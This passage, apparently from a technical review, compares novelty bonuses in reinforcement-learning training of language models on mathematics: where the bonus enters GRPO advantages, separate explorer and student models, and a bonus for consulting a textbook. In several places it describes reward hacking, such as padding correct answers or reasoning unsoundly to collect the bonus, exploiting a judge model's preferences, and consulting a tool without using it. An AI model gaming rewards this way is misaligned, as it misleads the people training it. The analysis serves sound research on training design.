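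The gate doesn't help with problems the model has never solved, which are often the ones that most need exploration. If every answer in a group is wrong, both the advantages and the bonuses are zero. Hu and colleagues therefore also save the beginnings of failed solutions and have the model continue from one of them in a later batch. The program picks the beginning that the model wrote with the least uncertainty about its next token. In a test on 600 partial solutions, this uncertainty correlated only weakly with the chance of success (−0.23), but more strongly than any of 20 alternatives did. Without the novelty bonus, restarting from these beginnings raised pass@1 by 0.9 points over GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2.

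A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a good solution. A model could solve the problem in the usual way and add irrelevant text, or reach the right number through unsound steps, and it would still pass the gate and receive the novelty bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum found that models trained with the bonus typically wrote reasoning that supported their final answers less well, though the effect was mild by the end of training.

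Many tasks have no reliable check. In creative writing, for example, a designer might use another language model to score stories against a list of criteria. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model on such scores using a fixed list of criteria. The score kept rising during training, but the share of its stories that an outside judge preferred to the original model's stopped improving consistently. A gate based on that score would gradually let through text that exploits the scoring model's preferences.

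### Where the bonus enters the calculation

Even with a gate, GRPO can turn a small bonus into a penalty for correct answers. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct. Three have a novelty of 0.05 and one has 0.15, and the bonus weight is 1. If GRPO normalises the rewards after the bonus is added, they are 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.15 before normalisation, with a mean of 1.075 and a standard deviation of 0.043. The most novel answer has an advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58.

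These are the same advantages as in a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A difference of 0.1 in novelty therefore makes training discourage three correct solutions as strongly as if they had been wrong. Halving the bonus weight changes the rewards to 1.025 and 1.075, which halves both the gap between them and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. In groups like this, a schedule that reduces the weight has no effect until the weight reaches zero.

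The bonus also distorts advantages in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Suppose two answers are wrong and two are correct, and the correct ones have novelties of 0 and 1. Without a bonus, the correct answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the program adds the bonus before computing advantages, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The advantage of the correct answer with zero novelty then falls from 1 to 0.30, even though the answer is still correct.

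ExTra adds the bonus after normalisation instead:

final advantage = normalised advantage from correctness + γ × novelty

where γ is the bonus weight, not the discount factor. For the four correct answers, correctness now contributes zero, and the final advantages are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15 with γ = 1. Training encourages all four, and the most novel one slightly more. In the mixed group, the final advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 2. A smaller γ reduces the effect of novelty in every group, so the designer regains control over the weight.

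The drawback is that the advantages no longer average zero within a group. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) studied this issue for a different training objective in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. Advantages that were never negative made the updates noisier, and centring them on zero reduced the variance of the updates by 77% in one model. A designer could subtract an average bonus, but this would again give some correct answers a negative advantage in groups where every answer is correct.

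Hu and colleagues justify their placement of the bonus by analysing the formula. Their training results show that the complete method works, but not how much the placement contributes. On Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO averaged 47.1 on pass@1 and 66.4 on pass@16. Adding the novelty bonus raised these to 51.1 and 70.6, and also adding the restarts raised them to 52.0 and 73.2. The gains on Nemotron-1.5B were smaller, at 1.0 point on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16.

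The bonus weight still matters when the bonus has a gate and enters after normalisation. With restarts in every run, Hu and colleagues obtained these results:

| Bonus weight γ | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

With the novelty bonus weighted at 5, the model did worse than with plain GRPO. At that weight, a maximally novel correct answer gains 5 units of advantage from novelty, several times what correctness typically contributes.

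Some training methods avoid the problem by discarding groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, generates new groups until it has enough with mixed results. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, this took about three times as many groups per training step. Discarding groups also removes those in which a bonus could have encouraged variety among correct answers. A program that filters by total reward instead of correctness might keep these groups because the answers within them have different novelty bonuses, and the distortion would remain.

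### Separate models for exploring and for the task

Punjwani and Goldblum argue that the trained model itself should not receive the bonus. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), adapts the idea of separate exploration and task policies from classical reinforcement learning. In their version, the two models share no parameters during training, and only selected solutions pass from one to the other. One round has three stages:

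1. **Explorer.** A copy of the starting model trains with DAPO and a gated RND bonus.
2. **Filter.** The program keeps solutions that have a correct final answer, finish within a length limit and don't get stuck in repetition. It then selects the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. **Student.** Another copy of the starting model learns to imitate these solutions. It then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

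The filter keeps one solution per problem so that the problems the explorer solves most often don't dominate the student's training. The student's training doesn't use the novelty bonus or the explorer's failed attempts. After each round, the student becomes the starting model for the next explorer and the next student, which train on new problems.

The full method runs several explorers in parallel over four rounds. The bonus weight falls from 0.75 in the first round to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 in the later rounds. With one explorer per round, this schedule did better in every round than a fixed weight of 0.5. The RND networks start afresh in every round, so the raw bonus rises again and the schedule has to reduce its influence.

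Punjwani and Goldblum tested three small models with 300 reinforcement learning updates per run. ExpDis used 200 updates for the explorers and 100 for the students. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64, in that order, over five sets of mathematics problems, including three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
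|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO with four times as many updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full method | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

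The direct bonus lowered both scores by about half a point in all three models, even though it had a gate. The drop is small, but average accuracy was also lower when the researchers repeated the comparison with weights from 0.25 to 2 and three random seeds. Separate models scored 6.2 points higher than DAPO on pass@1 with Qwen3-1.7B. Even one round did better than DAPO did with four times as many updates.

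The model trained with the direct RND bonus also fell below its starting point on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, which the mathematics reward didn't measure. Punjwani and Goldblum describe the drops as modest and found no such loss with ExpDis. They explain that a model could lose most of its knowledge and still earn a high reward for mathematics. Further training on that reward therefore won't necessarily repair the damage. They expect larger losses in longer training runs but did not test this.

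On the 2024 AIME, ExpDis outscored DAPO only when it used both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning. It scored 52.8 with both and 49.8 when either was removed, while DAPO scored 50.1. The exam has only 30 problems, so the 2.7-point advantage is less than one extra problem solved on average.

That comparison doesn't isolate the novelty bonus, because every ExpDis version in it uses a novelty-seeking explorer. Part of the gain could come from copying a model's best solutions and then training again, which earlier methods do without a bonus. Of the different weights tested, about 0.5 produced the best student, which suggests that novelty does matter. The type of bonus mattered less. In a single round with Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 was 48.9 with RND, 48.1 with an elliptical bonus, and 47.4 with a bonus for distance from the nearest earlier solutions.

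Too much exploration can still reduce the variety of the student's answers, even when the explorer and student are separate. As the bonus weight rose from 0.5 to 2, the explorer went from 12.6 to 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, while the student fell from 9.9 to 7.9, below the 8.5 of a model trained with plain DAPO. An explorer that varies its answers this much may produce fewer good solutions for the student to learn from.

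These experiments are small by the standards of language model training. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, each run used 300 updates of 64 answers, or 19,200 answers, and the reward covered only mathematics. The gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds, but the best arrangement may differ for larger models, longer runs or tasks with many steps.

### Studies in which a direct bonus helped

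Other studies found that a direct bonus improved the model. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, the simple bonus for rare answers helped the models solve more training problems, but the gains on new problems were inconsistent. The researchers suggest that the bonus led the models to repeat wrong answers too often. A program that checks answers always gives the same result for the same answer, so repeating a wrong one reveals nothing new.

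Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that, because 1/√4 = 0.5. In a group where every answer is correct, this rule would soon penalise correct answers, so the program sets the bonus to zero there. Another version penalises answers that appear more than once in the same group. Averaged over three seeds, both versions beat GRPO on new problems for nearly every k from 1 to 32.

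The count over all of training helped the model find more solutions during training, while the penalty for repetition within a group preserved more variety in the final model. On problems not yet solved, models gave an average of 4.8 different answers per group of eight with GRPO, 4.9 with the count and 5.4 with the penalty. The count can't ensure variety within a group, because a model can earn the full bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times.

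Tuyls and colleagues found the largest benefit when the model had many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, their version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct needed 80 attempts to match the success rate that the GRPO version reached with 256. GRPO did better than the untrained model with few attempts but worse with many, and the bonus prevented this loss. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also adds an RND bonus directly to the reward.

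The studies disagree partly because they test different things:

| Study | Models | Direct bonus | Gate | Where the bonus enters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* | 7 and 8 billion parameters | Rare or unrepeated answers | No | After normalisation | Gains at most values of k |
| Tuyls and colleagues | 7 billion | Leverage scores | No | In the reward | Gains mainly at large k |
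| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 and 1.7 billion | Distance between embeddings | Yes | After normalisation | Gains at k = 1 and 16 |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | 1.7 to 4 billion | RND | Yes | In the reward | Small losses, including in general abilities |

The results conflict most clearly for Qwen3-1.7B, where the direct bonus raised pass@1 by 4.0 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment but lowered it by 0.5 points in Punjwani and Goldblum's. The placement of the bonus could explain the difference, but so could how novelty was measured or how much the model was trained. Hu and colleagues trained on about 768,000 answers, 40 times as many as Punjwani and Goldblum, but limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, compared with Punjwani and Goldblum's limit of 32,768.

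The baselines also differ. Hu and colleagues measured their gain against GRPO, while Punjwani and Goldblum used DAPO, which had scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO in their own tests with this model. A direct bonus can look better against GRPO than against DAPO for that reason. A gain in mathematics doesn't rule out a loss of general knowledge, so a designer who uses any of these bonuses should test general knowledge before and after training.

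To raise pass@k, a designer can train on it directly instead of adding a bonus. Takashiro and colleagues reward each answer by its expected improvement over the best of K − 1 other answers. If each answer is correct with probability p, a correct answer is an improvement only when all the others are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(K−1). For K = 4, this is 0.73 when p is 0.1 but only 0.001 when p is 0.9. The objective therefore gives little reward for becoming even more certain on easy problems. There is also no separate bonus for the model to exploit, but like the correctness gate, this objective gives no signal until at least one answer is correct.

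### A bonus for consulting a textbook

A bonus can also encourage a model to use a source of information it would otherwise neglect. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical statements. The model could view a textbook's table of contents, search the text and read sections. Another language model checked each proof eight times, and the proof counted as correct only if it passed all eight checks.

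A correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The program added a bonus if the proof was correct and the model had successfully consulted the book at least once. The bonus fell from 1 to 0.25 over 50 training steps. Kong and colleagues also tested "tool credit", in which a frozen copy of the original model judges each consultation and shifts credit away from unhelpful ones. These are the results on test problems:

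| Training | Proofs correct | Attempts that used the book | Consultations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 36.9% | 1.5 |
| Correctness only | 74.9% | 6.7% | 0.3 |
| Correctness and bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% | 5.9 |
| Correctness, bonus and tool credit | 79.5% | 58.4% | 3.0 |

Training on correctness alone greatly improved the proofs, but the model almost stopped using the book, perhaps because it could now solve more problems without it. The bonus reversed the decline in book use and raised accuracy by another 2.1 points. The gain was 2.9 points on subjects the training had not covered, compared with 1.1 on new problems from the training textbooks, which suggests that consulting the book helps most with unfamiliar material.

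This bonus rewards an action that may lead to new information, without measuring whether the information is new. A model receives JAMEL's coverage reward only when an action runs new code, but it receives this bonus every time it opens the textbook and then writes a correct proof. It could therefore earn the bonus while ignoring the textbook's contents. The bonus also fails the exhaustibility test, because it falls on a fixed schedule rather than as the model becomes familiar with a textbook, and it never reaches zero. Tool credit halved the number of consultations while raising accuracy, which suggests that the bonus alone had encouraged many unnecessary ones.
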